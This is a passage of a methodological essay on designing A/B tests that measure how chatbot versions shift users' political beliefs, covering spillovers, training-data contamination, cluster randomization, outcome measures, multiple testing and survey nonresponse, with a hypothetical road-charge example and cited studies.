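Unlike a reminder to vote, an opinion about a road charge is something a husband can argue with. The table shows what would happen if every user lived with one other user, the provider assigned each user to a group separately, and A's direct effect was two points.

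| Share of the direct effect that passes to the partner | Effect in an ordinary A/B test | Full-launch effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −30% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| −120% | 2.0 | −0.4 |

The test result is the same in every row because half the people in each arm have a partner with version A. If 30 percent of the effect passes to partners, having such a partner adds 0.6 points. This raises the average in both arms by 0.3 points, so the difference between the arms doesn't include the indirect effect. If people react against their partners' views, the test overstates the effect of a full launch. It gets the sign wrong only if their reaction is larger than the change in their partners' views, which seems unlikely.

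These figures assume that the two influences add together. If version A works by telling people a fact, a husband who has already heard it from his wife learns nothing new from his own chatbot, and the measured effect would be less than two points.

### Answers that travel further

Someone may paste version A's answer into a neighbourhood group chat, where users from both arms read it. If the answer shifts both arms' beliefs equally, the difference between the arms stays the same, as in the couples' case, and the test doesn't detect the shift. If users of version A had already seen the same points, the pasted answer persuades mainly users of version B, and the difference shrinks. If the answer annoys users of version B and they ask their own version for counterarguments, the difference grows.

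Text written with one version and published online can also change the other version's answers. If a resident uses A to write a blog post about the charge, and B finds the post in a web search and summarises it, B's answers become more like A's and the measured effect shrinks. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters in a chatbot experiment.

Blocking a route by which one group can influence the other changes what the experiment measures. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes a social media experiment in which an automated system immediately hid each new comment from other users, so everyone saw only the comments the researchers had chosen. The researchers could estimate the effect of a fixed comment section, but not of the discussion it would have started. Similarly, a provider that disabled sharing in both groups would be testing a chatbot whose answers spread less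 than usual.

Chatbots may also change whom people listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people judged political statements, saw other participants' answers and chose whom to follow. Some also saw messages from a bot that had access to the correct answer. The people followed by participants with a bot, not counting the bot itself, averaged 1.55 on a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (fully wrong), compared with 2.02 for the people followed by participants without one. Part of this gap may be because the other participants in the networks with bots had bots of their own.

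### Training both versions on everyone's conversations

Contamination can also happen between users who never meet, if the provider trains its models on their conversations during the experiment. The process would work like this:

1. The provider randomly assigns users to version A or B, and both arms produce conversations and ratings.
2. It pools these data. The arms contribute different material, partly because people change what they ask in response to the answers they get.
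3. It trains the next update of both versions on the pool, or trains a component that they share, such as a reward model.
4. Version B has now learned from people's reactions to A, and version A from their reactions to B. What a user reads depends on what happened in the other arm.
5. The new answers produce new data, which go into the next round of training.

If contamination makes the two versions more alike, the measured effect shrinks. Suppose each monthly update halves the difference between them. Over three months, the average difference would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or 58 percent of the original.

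Most of the evidence comes from systems that recommend videos and other content. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined an experiment that promoted recently published content in some countries and left the algorithm unchanged in others. In the unchanged countries, people watched recent content more if their tastes overlapped more with those of people in the treated countries, apparently because data shared between the groups spread part of the treatment's effect. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous evidence.

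Shared data can also make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this for simple algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards. One algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far, so on its own it can get stuck with a poor one. Another sometimes tries alternatives, which sacrifices some reward but helps it find better options. When they share data, the first can use the second's discoveries without that sacrifice, and can appear to perform better. As a check, the researchers suggest giving the apparent winner to more users. If overall results get worse, the comparison probably has the wrong sign. Their proof concerns performance, and it is unclear how often the same reversal would occur for beliefs.

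### Separate data, weighting and freezing

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) compared four ways of training during an experiment, using a simulated video platform with 1.28 million users. The experiment tested a setting that gave slightly more weight to viewing time and so favoured long videos. The first two columns of figures below concern the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points. The last column shows how often a standard test found a difference when both arms had the same setting, which should happen about 5 percent of the time.

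| Training method | Average error | Spread across repeated tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the data from both arms | +1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Stop training during the test | +1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Train each arm on its own data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weight the pooled data | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Separate training removes most of the average error, but the results vary much more, probably because two models trained on different users come to differ by chance. Everyone in an arm gets the same model, so adding users does not average out these differences. A provider that fine-tuned two chatbots separately would have the same problem. It would need to train several models with each method to show that the method changes beliefs, and not just that one particular model does.

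Separate training also leaves each model with less data. When only 20 percent of Si's simulated users had the new setting, the average error grew to −1.9 points. As one remedy, Brennan and colleagues describe using two arms of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

Weighting uses the pooled data but adjusts how much each item counts. A separate model estimates the probability that an item came from arm A. If the arms are the same size, the item's weight in training A is that probability divided by 0.5. For example, if 80 percent of conversations of some kind come from arm A, all conversations of that kind get a weight of 1.6 when the provider trains A and 0.4 when it trains B. Conversations equally common in both arms get a weight of 1 in each, so both versions train on them at full weight. Estimating the probability would be harder for open-ended chatbot conversations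 than for a choice between long and short videos.

The provider could also assign fewer users to the treated arm so that it contributes little to the pool. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), only 10 percent of users received the treatment, which limited but did not eliminate this contamination.

For most experiments on beliefs, the provider could keep participants' conversations out of training until the experiment ends. Stopping training produced errors in the simulation because the aim was to predict how a recommender would behave after learning from its users. A provider comparing two finished chatbots doesn't need to predict that. Chatbots also tend to change in separate updates, such as the five that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas recommenders often learn continuously. So a short experiment may end before any of its conversations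 affect a model that users see.

### Assigning whole households

Keeping conversations out of training doesn't stop a couple from influencing each other's beliefs over dinner. The provider can account for this with cluster randomization, which assigns groups instead of individuals, so both partners get the same version. If 30 percent of the direct effect passes between partners, comparing couples with version A to couples with version B gives the full-launch effect of 2.6 points.

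Social media companies have long assigned connected users to the same group in their own product tests, according to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025). A chatbot provider may be able to identify some households from family subscriptions and some workplaces from business accounts, but it usually has no list of its users' friends.

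Cluster randomization is less precise because people in the same household tend to think alike, so a second member adds less information than a stranger would. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each cluster, and ρ (rho) is the within-cluster correlation, the share of the outcome's total variance that lies between clusters. For households of three with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.2, or 1.4. An experiment that needed 100,000 users when assigning them individually would need 140,000 when assigning whole households, or about 46,700 households. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* credits this formula to Donner, Birkett and Buck and notes that it assumes clusters of equal size.

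The correlation has to come from data on the outcome being studied. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations fall between 0 and 0.2, but couples may agree about a road charge more than students in a seminar agree about any subject. For households of three, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the design effect to 2.

Cluster randomization can still reduce the number of users needed if enough of the effect passes between people. For couples with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.2. But the effect to detect is now 2.6 points instead of 2, and the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The household experiment would need 1.2 × (2 ÷ 2.6)², or about 0.71, times as many users as an experiment that randomizes individuals.

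### Varying the share of people treated

Cluster randomization alone doesn't show how much of the effect on a user comes from other people. In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran proposed a two-stage design, also called a saturation design, that can separate this part from the effect of the user's own treatment. The provider first randomly assigns each cluster a share of people to treat, then randomly picks which people in the cluster to treat.

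Suppose the clusters are towns. Average support for the charge is 50 without version A, a user's own access to A raises it by 2 points, and having everyone else in town on A raises it by another point. If the second effect is proportional to the share of people with A, the averages look like this:

| Share of the town assigned to A | Users with B | Users with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – |
| 50% | 50.5 | 52.5 |
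| 100% | – | 53.0 |

In the half-treated towns, users of A and B differ by 2 points, which is what an ordinary A/B test would measure. Contamination puts users of B in those towns 0.5 points above users of B in towns without A. The full-launch effect, the difference between towns where everyone has A and towns where everyone has B, is 3 points.

The half-treated towns contribute little to that last comparison. *Causal clustering* (2023) therefore recommends giving everyone in a cluster the same treatment if the main concern is bias in the estimate of the overall effect, and varying the share of people treated across clusters if researchers want to study spillovers.

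### Changes that reach everyone

Suppose journalists in the road-charge city draft articles with a chatbot, officials use it to write the public consultation, and its description of the charge becomes the usual one. Support for the charge rises by five points among everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. An experiment that randomly withholds the chatbot from individual users would show no effect, even if nobody in the holdout group uses a rival chatbot, because both groups read the same newspaper.

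Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this objection to social media experiments, arguing that polarization and similar outcomes arise from interactions between people, so adding up effects on individuals can't give the effect on society. They expect individual-level experiments to usually underestimate the effect on society, and cite a Facebook experiment on voting in which the reported effect through friends was more than four times the direct one. Experiments could also overestimate it. If every resident heard the same case for the charge, its opponents might organise a campaign that a small experiment wouldn't provoke.

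Chatbots may affect people beyond their own conversations. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites evidence that spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT's release. But a change in vocabulary is very different from a change in political opinion, and a comparison over time can't easily rule out other causes.

One response is to randomize larger units. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend this and point to experiments that assigned whole Reddit communities or municipalities. A provider could roll out a feature to cities in random order and survey both users and non-users. That would capture changes in local newspapers, councils and conversation.

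Randomizing by city would require a large number of cities. With 50,000 users in each and a within-city correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 501, so forty cities with two million users would provide about as much information as 4,000 individually assigned users. Surveying more people in the same cities would hardly help, because each city can count for at most 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, independent people.

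National news also crosses city boundaries, and effects seem to have spread between countries through the shared training data in Brennan and colleagues' experiment. A two-stage design could show whether the effect grows with the share of neighbours who use the chatbot, but it cannot detect influence that reaches every town equally. Norms may also take years to change, far longer than a provider could withhold a feature from half a country.

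A user-level experiment still gives a partial answer that is useful for some decisions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that an experiment on giving up social media can inform one person's decision to take a break, since she too would be leaving a platform that everyone else still uses. If version A moves its users' opinions by two points more than version B, a provider has reason to look into A before launching it, whatever other effects A might have on the city. A result of zero is much less reassuring, because the chatbot could still make the charge more popular everywhere even if switching one person from B to A makes little difference to her.

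## Measuring beliefs and behaviour after assignment

Once users have spent some weeks with version A or B, the provider has to find out what they think of the road charge. It can ask them, test what they know, or look at what they do. The table compares seven outcomes the provider could measure.

| Outcome | What it captures | Noise | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question inside the chat | Opinion while using the product | High for a single question | Users may repeat what the chatbot just told them |
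| Survey by an outside organisation | Opinion away from the product | Moderate, and lower with several questions | People who answer may differ from people who don't |
| Quiz on facts | Knowledge | Lucky guesses | People may look up the answers, perhaps in the chatbot |
| Forecast with a cash reward | What people expect to happen | High, because few people are used to giving probabilities | People may copy somebody else's forecast |
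| Petition | Willingness to back a cause by name | High if few people sign | Misses people who change their minds but never sign anything |
| Donation | Support that costs money | High, because a few people may give most of the money | Depends on income as well as opinion |
| Official record | Public acts, such as voting | Low for each record, but the effects are often tiny | Matching misses some people |

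A survey question can also be too coarse. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100 percent, before and after reading an AI's answer. The researchers separately measured whether people crossed the midpoint (a belief switch) and how far they moved (a belief shift). Very confident answers shifted beliefs but were less effective at switching them. A yes-or-no question about the road charge would miss a drop in someone's support from 70 to 60.

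Paying people for accurate forecasts can give them a reason to answer honestly. The provider could ask for the probability p that traffic in the centre will fall by a tenth within a year, and pay 1 − (p − outcome)² dollars, where the outcome is 1 if traffic falls that much and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 70 percent can expect 79 cents if she says so, but only 70 cents if she claims to be certain. However, people who make the same traffic forecast can still disagree about the charge.

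Rewards can change what people do as well as what they report. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow particular creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Every two weeks, they offered some participants $20 for correct answers to a quiz about those creators. These participants spent about 10 percent more time on social media. A paid quiz about the road charge might lead people to use the chatbot to prepare, which would make the quiz part of the treatment.

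### Asking away from the product

If a question about the road charge appears in ChatGPT just after a conversation about it, some users will guess what the company wants to know, and others will politely agree with the chatbot. These reactions can bias the two arms differently because A and B have told their users different things. Suppose neither version has changed anyone's opinion, but one in ten of A's users raises her answer by five points to match what A said. The survey would then show a half-point effect that doesn't exist.

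An outside polling organisation can avoid giving users this cue. It could recruit residents for a survey on local issues, get permission to link their answers to their accounts with several online services, and ask about the charge along with parks, schools and policing. The provider then assigns the accounts to versions. Some weeks later, the pollster repeats the questions under its own name, without mentioning chatbots or knowing which version each person has. Respondents can't tell from the survey which answer would please anyone, and the chatbot's last message is no longer on the screen. The drawbacks are that more people may ignore the survey and that political opinions are sensitive data.

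It is unclear how much distortion this prevents. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. That is reassuring for ordinary survey experiments, but people who have confided in a chatbot for months may be more eager to agree with it than with a researcher they have never met.

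### Reading beliefs from users' messages

Most users never reveal an opinion in their messages, so a provider can't replace a survey by having a language model infer opinions from the messages it already has. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations from three public datasets and found political content in only 3.9 percent. Most of the users in those political conversations wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few expressed a view.

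People can also express different views without having changed their beliefs. Zu compared conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. American users did not discuss politics much more often after the call, but when they did, they were more likely to take a position, used more emotional language and expressed more extreme views. Users elsewhere showed no comparable change. The result probably prompted Americans to say what they already thought, though some may have changed their minds that night.

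A new model version can have the same effect. If version B's replies often include "What do you think?", its users will volunteer more opinions. If version A's replies are formal, its users may write more formally, and if the replies often include "cleaner air", users may repeat the phrase without supporting the charge any more than before. The classifier then performs differently in the two arms, as in this example, where real support is the same in both.

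| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who support the charge | 40% | 40% |
| Supporters whom the classifier labels as supporters | 90% | 70% |
| Other users whom it labels as supporters | 10% | 10% |
| Apparent support | 42% | 34% |

Version A appears to raise support by eight points. If the classifier had the error rates in the version A column for both arms, the measured difference would be a fifth smaller than the real one but in the same direction.

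Language models often guess a user's politics from very little evidence. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which one model inferred a "practical, centrist mindset" from a user's concern for accurate data, while another replied that the conversation offered no basis for a guess. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), assistants treated scripted users' few stated views on a single topic as evidence of a whole political identity. Such a model might place a van driver on the political right because she objects to the charge. Mitchell and colleagues warn that scores computed from text are at best weak approximations, tied to the context in which researchers validated them.

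The provider can reduce these errors by having people label a random sample of messages from each arm, without knowing which arm they came from, and estimating the classifier's error rates separately for A and B. *RAW* (2026), a method for measuring how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, calculates how much mislabelling related to the outcome would reverse a result, and compares that with how often an independent AI judge disagrees with the labels. But human labellers can't recover the opinions of people who never expressed one. The messages are more useful for finding out how often each version discussed the charge and what it said.

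### Choosing topics before looking at the results

People discuss nearly everything with chatbots, so a provider could compare versions of its chatbot on hundreds of topics. If it tests 20 unrelated topics on which the versions don't differ, using the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A provider that keeps testing topics until it finds a difference will therefore usually find one, even if none exists.

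To prevent this, the provider can publish a fixed set of questions and its planned analysis before the experiment. The questions should cover topics that the versions handle differently and common public issues chosen without looking at either version's answers. The set should also include a few questions that neither version should affect, since a difference between users' answers to these would suggest a fault in the assignment or the survey.

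It should also pair contested questions, such as whether the charge is fair, with ones that have known answers, such as whether it applies on Sundays. If version A makes people more supportive of the charge and better informed about it, new facts may explain part of the change. If it makes them more supportive but they get more of the facts wrong, the provider has a clearer reason to worry.

The provider can combine several questions about the same policy into an index. It divides each answer by its standard deviation, reverses the negative questions so that a higher score always means more support, and averages the results. If there are five questions and each pair of answers has a correlation of 0.3, the average has a standard deviation of √((1 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 5), or 0.66. An effect of 0.05 SD on every question becomes about 0.075 SD on the index, which is easier to detect. An index works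 badly if the effects go in different directions. If version A increases support for the charge but reduces support for bus lanes, an index of support for transport policies may not change.

A provider that tests for effects on several topics needs to correct for the number of tests. Suppose five topics give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.029, 0.20 and 0.61. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by five, so only the topic at 0.004 passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and accepts everything up to the last one below its threshold. Here that is 0.029, so three topics pass. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results. A provider screening for problems to investigate would probably prefer Benjamini–Hochberg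 because it misses fewer of them.

A fixed battery can miss topics nobody thought of. The provider can look for these in a random half of the users and test what it finds in the other half. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, recommend splitting the sample this way when a language model suggests how texts from two arms differ. They also want people to label the texts before researchers make any claim about what the difference is.

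The analysis plan should also cover the spread of opinions, since a flattering version can push users' opinions further apart without changing the average. Suppose half the users average 70 out of 100, the other half average 30, and the standard deviation within each half is 10. The overall standard deviation is about 22, and it rises to about 27 if each half moves five points further from the other. Careless answers could also raise the standard deviation, so the provider should check whether the gap has widened between people who supported the charge before assignment and those who opposed it. People's feelings about their opponents may change separately from their policy views, so *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) measures both after conversations with a chatbot.

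### Following people over time

Survey timing matters as much as the questions. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used a rating taken one week after a five-minute chat as its main outcome, and the study of partisan expectations contacted participants again after at least a month. In a product test, people keep using their assigned version, so continued use can add to an effect while the effect of earlier use fades.

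Suppose each week with version A adds 0.2 points to support for the charge, and 90 percent of the existing effect remains a week later. The effect is 0.2 points after one week, about 0.7 after four and 1.4 after twelve, and it levels off at 2. A one-week test would measure a tenth of the long-run effect. If the provider then gave everyone the same version and continued the surveys, half of the effect would disappear in about seven weeks. A faster decline would suggest that people had only been repeating recent answers.

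An effect that grows after the conversations have stopped would be more surprising. People might read more about the subject or persuade one another, but the growth can also come from how researchers chose whom to compare. Surveying the same people repeatedly can also prompt them to think about the charge, so the provider could survey a different random group each time.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report growth of this kind in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it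 was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven people rated the acts again about two weeks later.

| Average rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

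The effects seem to have lasted and strengthened slightly. However, the first rating determined which way the chatbot tried to move people's ratings, and extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people give them again (regression to the mean). This would make high ratings fall and low ones rise without any persuasion, but the average for the neutral chats would hardly move because it combines high and low ratings.

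Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral-chat acts into those rated above and below 5. Neither group's ratings had changed significantly right after the conversations, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the high-rated neutral-chat acts fell (p = 0.005), while ratings of the acts where the chatbot had argued for leniency stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it means that the gap between the persuaded ratings and comparable unpersuaded ones narrowed. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the claim that it grew is doubtful.

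The chatbot also immediately affected how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, but overall this effect was no longer detectable after two weeks. People later rated only acts they had already rated twice, so the experiment can't show whether their moral values changed more generally. A/B tests of two versions avoid the regression problem because the provider assigns users regardless of their starting opinions and can compare those who started with the same opinion.

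### Whether changed attitudes predict signatures

People may say they support a cause but do nothing about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In conversations averaging about seven minutes, AI models tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or the welfare of pigs. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive campaign updates.

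The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the campaign 8 pence more out of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. In the second, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD.

The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

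These correlations are across conditions, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They are also imprecise because there were so few conditions, with rough 95 percent intervals of −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, and each had only about 1,000 people, so chance could hide a moderate relationship.

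Other results from the study strengthen the evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour are separate. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, whereas the increase in signing came mainly from those who did. A version of ChatGPT could therefore add many signatures to a petition for the road charge without changing average support for the charge, and an opinion survey would miss this effect.

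Real actions can also reflect a wish to please. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part and offered them the petition straight after an AI had urged them to sign it. Users of a deployed product are not paid to listen, and they may sign days later on another website. The provider could ask the campaign for the number of signatures from each arm, using the same kind of anonymous matching that Facebook used for votes.

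### Linking assignment to voting records

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment Facebook ran on all adult users in the United States who logged in on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million people saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had clicked it. Another 611,044 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no message.

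American states publish who voted, though not for whom. The researchers obtained the records of 13 states that listed full names and dates of birth. Their ethics board had approved matching individuals directly, but Facebook wanted more protection for its users. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2013) explain the resulting method in *Yahtzee*, named after the dice game:

1. The researchers joined each voter's name and date of birth to a few random characters and hashed the result.
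2. They used the hashes to sort the voter records into small groups, and counted how many people in each group had voted.
3. Facebook hashed its users' names and birth dates in the same way, so anyone who appeared in both datasets landed in the same group in each.
4. Facebook gave every user the count for her group, without learning which members had voted.
5. Both sides repeated this many times with new random characters, which put each person in a different group each time.

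With groups of five and a turnout of 50 percent, the count for a voter's group averages 3, because it always includes her own vote and the other four people add two on average. The count averages 2 for a registered non-voter and 2.5 for someone who isn't in the records. After enough rounds, these differences show which kind of person a user probably is. The researchers chose an error rate of 5 percent, so the method still allowed a good guess about whether a particular person had voted. Such errors also shrink the measured effect. If they were equally common among voters and non-voters, a true effect of 0.43 percentage points would appear as 0.39.

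Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with friends' pictures than among people who saw no message, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.72. The message without pictures had no detectable effect. The interval is wide for an experiment this large because only about 1 percent of users saw no message.

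The records also show why it is risky to rely on what people say they did. The friends' pictures raised clicks on "I Voted" by 2.08 percentage points, more than five times their effect on turnout. A user's friends could see that she had clicked, so some people may have clicked to look good, and some real voters may have clicked only because their friends had.

The researchers estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The second figure is less certain because it depends on an estimated 0.224-point increase in turnout for each close friend who saw the message. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the assignments in simulations, chance alone produced increases of up to about 0.17 points.

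*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat in the 2012 presidential election, with 15 million matched users. Turnout was 74.08 percent among people assigned to see both a banner and their friends' voting posts, and 73.91 percent among those assigned to see neither, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

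The researchers could not limit this analysis to people who logged in on election day, as they had in 2010. Facebook had sent phone notifications to some people in the banner group, which led some to log in who otherwise wouldn't have, and the logged-in groups differed in age. The researchers therefore compared everyone they had matched, whether or not they had logged in. A chatbot provider could do the same with its assignment log and a state's voter file to learn whether version A had changed turnout in a referendum on the road charge, but it would still have to ask people how they voted.

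## Dropout and survey nonresponse

Unlike a voter file, which covers everyone who votes, a survey about the road charge covers only the people who answer it. A provider can lose the others in three ways: some users never answer a survey, some answer the first one and then stop, and some dislike their version of the chatbot so much that they leave, so surveys inside the app can't reach them.

Most people do not respond to online surveys. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, a Google study, cite an average response rate below 10 percent. Duan, Weng and colleagues at LinkedIn (2019), in *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, cite a far lower average of 0.75 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for surveys sent by post. They say that surveys inside a product usually get higher response rates than emailed ones. Published response rates for surveys inside chatbots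 are hard to find.

### Low response and unequal response

Suppose 5 percent of users in each arm answer the survey, and the version they used has no influence on who answers. The people who answer are then comparable across arms, and the difference between the arms is a fair estimate of the effect on people who answer surveys, but the effect on everyone else may be different. If version A raises support for the charge by 2 points among those who answer and by 0.5 points among the rest, the average effect across all users is about 0.6 points, less than a third of the survey estimate.

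If the version does influence who answers, the survey can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose version A flatters its users, version B doesn't, and neither changes anyone's mind about the charge. Each arm has 500 younger users, whose support averages 60 out of 100, and 500 older users, whose support averages 40. Most of the younger users enjoy the flattery, while many of the older ones find it irritating and leave. After two months, the provider surveys everyone who still uses the app.

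| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger users who remain | 450 | 350 |
| Older users who remain | 250 | 350 |
| All users who remain | 700 | 700 |
| Their average support | 52.9 | 50.0 |

Version A appears to raise support by 2.9 points because the users who liked it stayed, and they already liked the charge. Both arms lost 300 people, so the provider would find nothing wrong if it compared only the totals. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a paper on running experiments over the internet, warns that different kinds of people can leave each arm even when the totals are equal. Comparing ages would reveal the problem here, since 64 percent of A's remaining users are younger, compared with 50 percent of B's.

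Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, analysed an experiment with 56,000 Wisconsin voters during the 2008 presidential election. Visits from canvassers trying to persuade people made infrequent voters less likely to answer a later survey. Duan and colleagues write that people who dislike a change to software are more likely to answer a survey in the new version than in the old one, which would make the new version look worse than it is.

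The way an app picks people to survey can also make response rates differ between versions. If it shows the survey on 1 percent of visits, someone who visits 10 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, compared with 18 percent for someone who visits 20 times. A version that brings people back more often would therefore collect more answers, especially from its most frequent users. LinkedIn had a similar problem with frequent users. For its general survey, it used a hash function to sort members into groups and surveyed one group each day. A chatbot provider could likewise choose whom to survey from the assignment log before anyone sees either version.

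### Weighting the answers

Inverse-probability weighting makes each respondent stand in for similar people who didn't answer. In the flattery example, 90 percent of younger users and 50 percent of older users stay with version A. The provider gives each younger respondent a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, and each older one a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. The groups of 450 younger and 250 older respondents then count as 500 people each, which returns average support to 50 and removes the false effect.

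Weighting works only if data are missing at random, meaning that respondents and nonrespondents have the same opinions on average once the provider accounts for what it knows about them. If flattery drove away the older users who most disliked the charge, weighting by age would remove only part of the error.

Yildiz and colleagues simulated 5,000 A/B tests in which neither version affected users' satisfaction, but 15 percent of users answered in one arm and 9 percent in the other. Simply comparing respondents showed a false difference of 7.1 percentage points, and inverse-probability weighting reduced it only to 5.7. A regression model that predicted everyone's answers removed almost all of the error on average, but its estimate in a single test was typically off by 6 points. The most accurate method was typically off by 2.9 points. Conditions were favourable because each method had the exact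 traits that determined who answered. When the methods had distorted versions of those traits, the regression's typical error rose to 10 points.

Chatbot providers have detailed usage data, but it may not predict users' politics. In the Wisconsin experiment described in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017), commercial scores and administrative data explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in which presidential candidate people said they supported. Weighting by such weak predictors can't remove much nonresponse bias, but a person's earlier answer to the same question is a much more useful predictor.

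In Zhao and colleagues' abstention experiment, people who gave up AI for 14 days became 0.099 SD less lonely relative to a group that gave it up for one day. The 14-day group was also 11.7 percentage points more likely to complete the final survey. The researchers used full-information maximum likelihood, which fits a model to every answer people gave, including those from people who later dropped out. They checked the main result with inverse-probability weighting and got a similar estimate.

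Both methods assume that data are missing at random. They can correct for lonelier people dropping out more often if that loneliness appears in earlier answers, but not for someone who became lonely after her last survey and dropped out for that reason.

### Trimming bounds

Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method that doesn't require this assumption. He wanted to know whether Job Corps, an American training programme, raised wages, but he could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. His method gives a range for the effect instead of a single estimate. Applied to the final survey in the abstention experiment, it works like this:

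1. Calculate the response rate in each group. In the 14-day group, 263 of 306 people responded (0.8595), and in the one-day group, 237 of 319 did (0.7429).
2. Assume that assignment affects response in one direction only. Here this means that being in the 14-day group made some people respond who otherwise wouldn't have, and stopped nobody from responding. The 14-day respondents are then a mixture of people who would have responded in either group and extra people who responded only because of their assignment.
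3. Calculate the extra people's share of the 14-day respondents. It is (0.8595 − 0.7429) ÷ 0.8595, or 13.6 percent, which is about 36 people.
4. Nobody knows which 36 they are, so consider the two extremes. Remove the 36 loneliest people from the 14-day group and compare the rest with the one-day group. Then put them back, remove the 36 least lonely and compare again.

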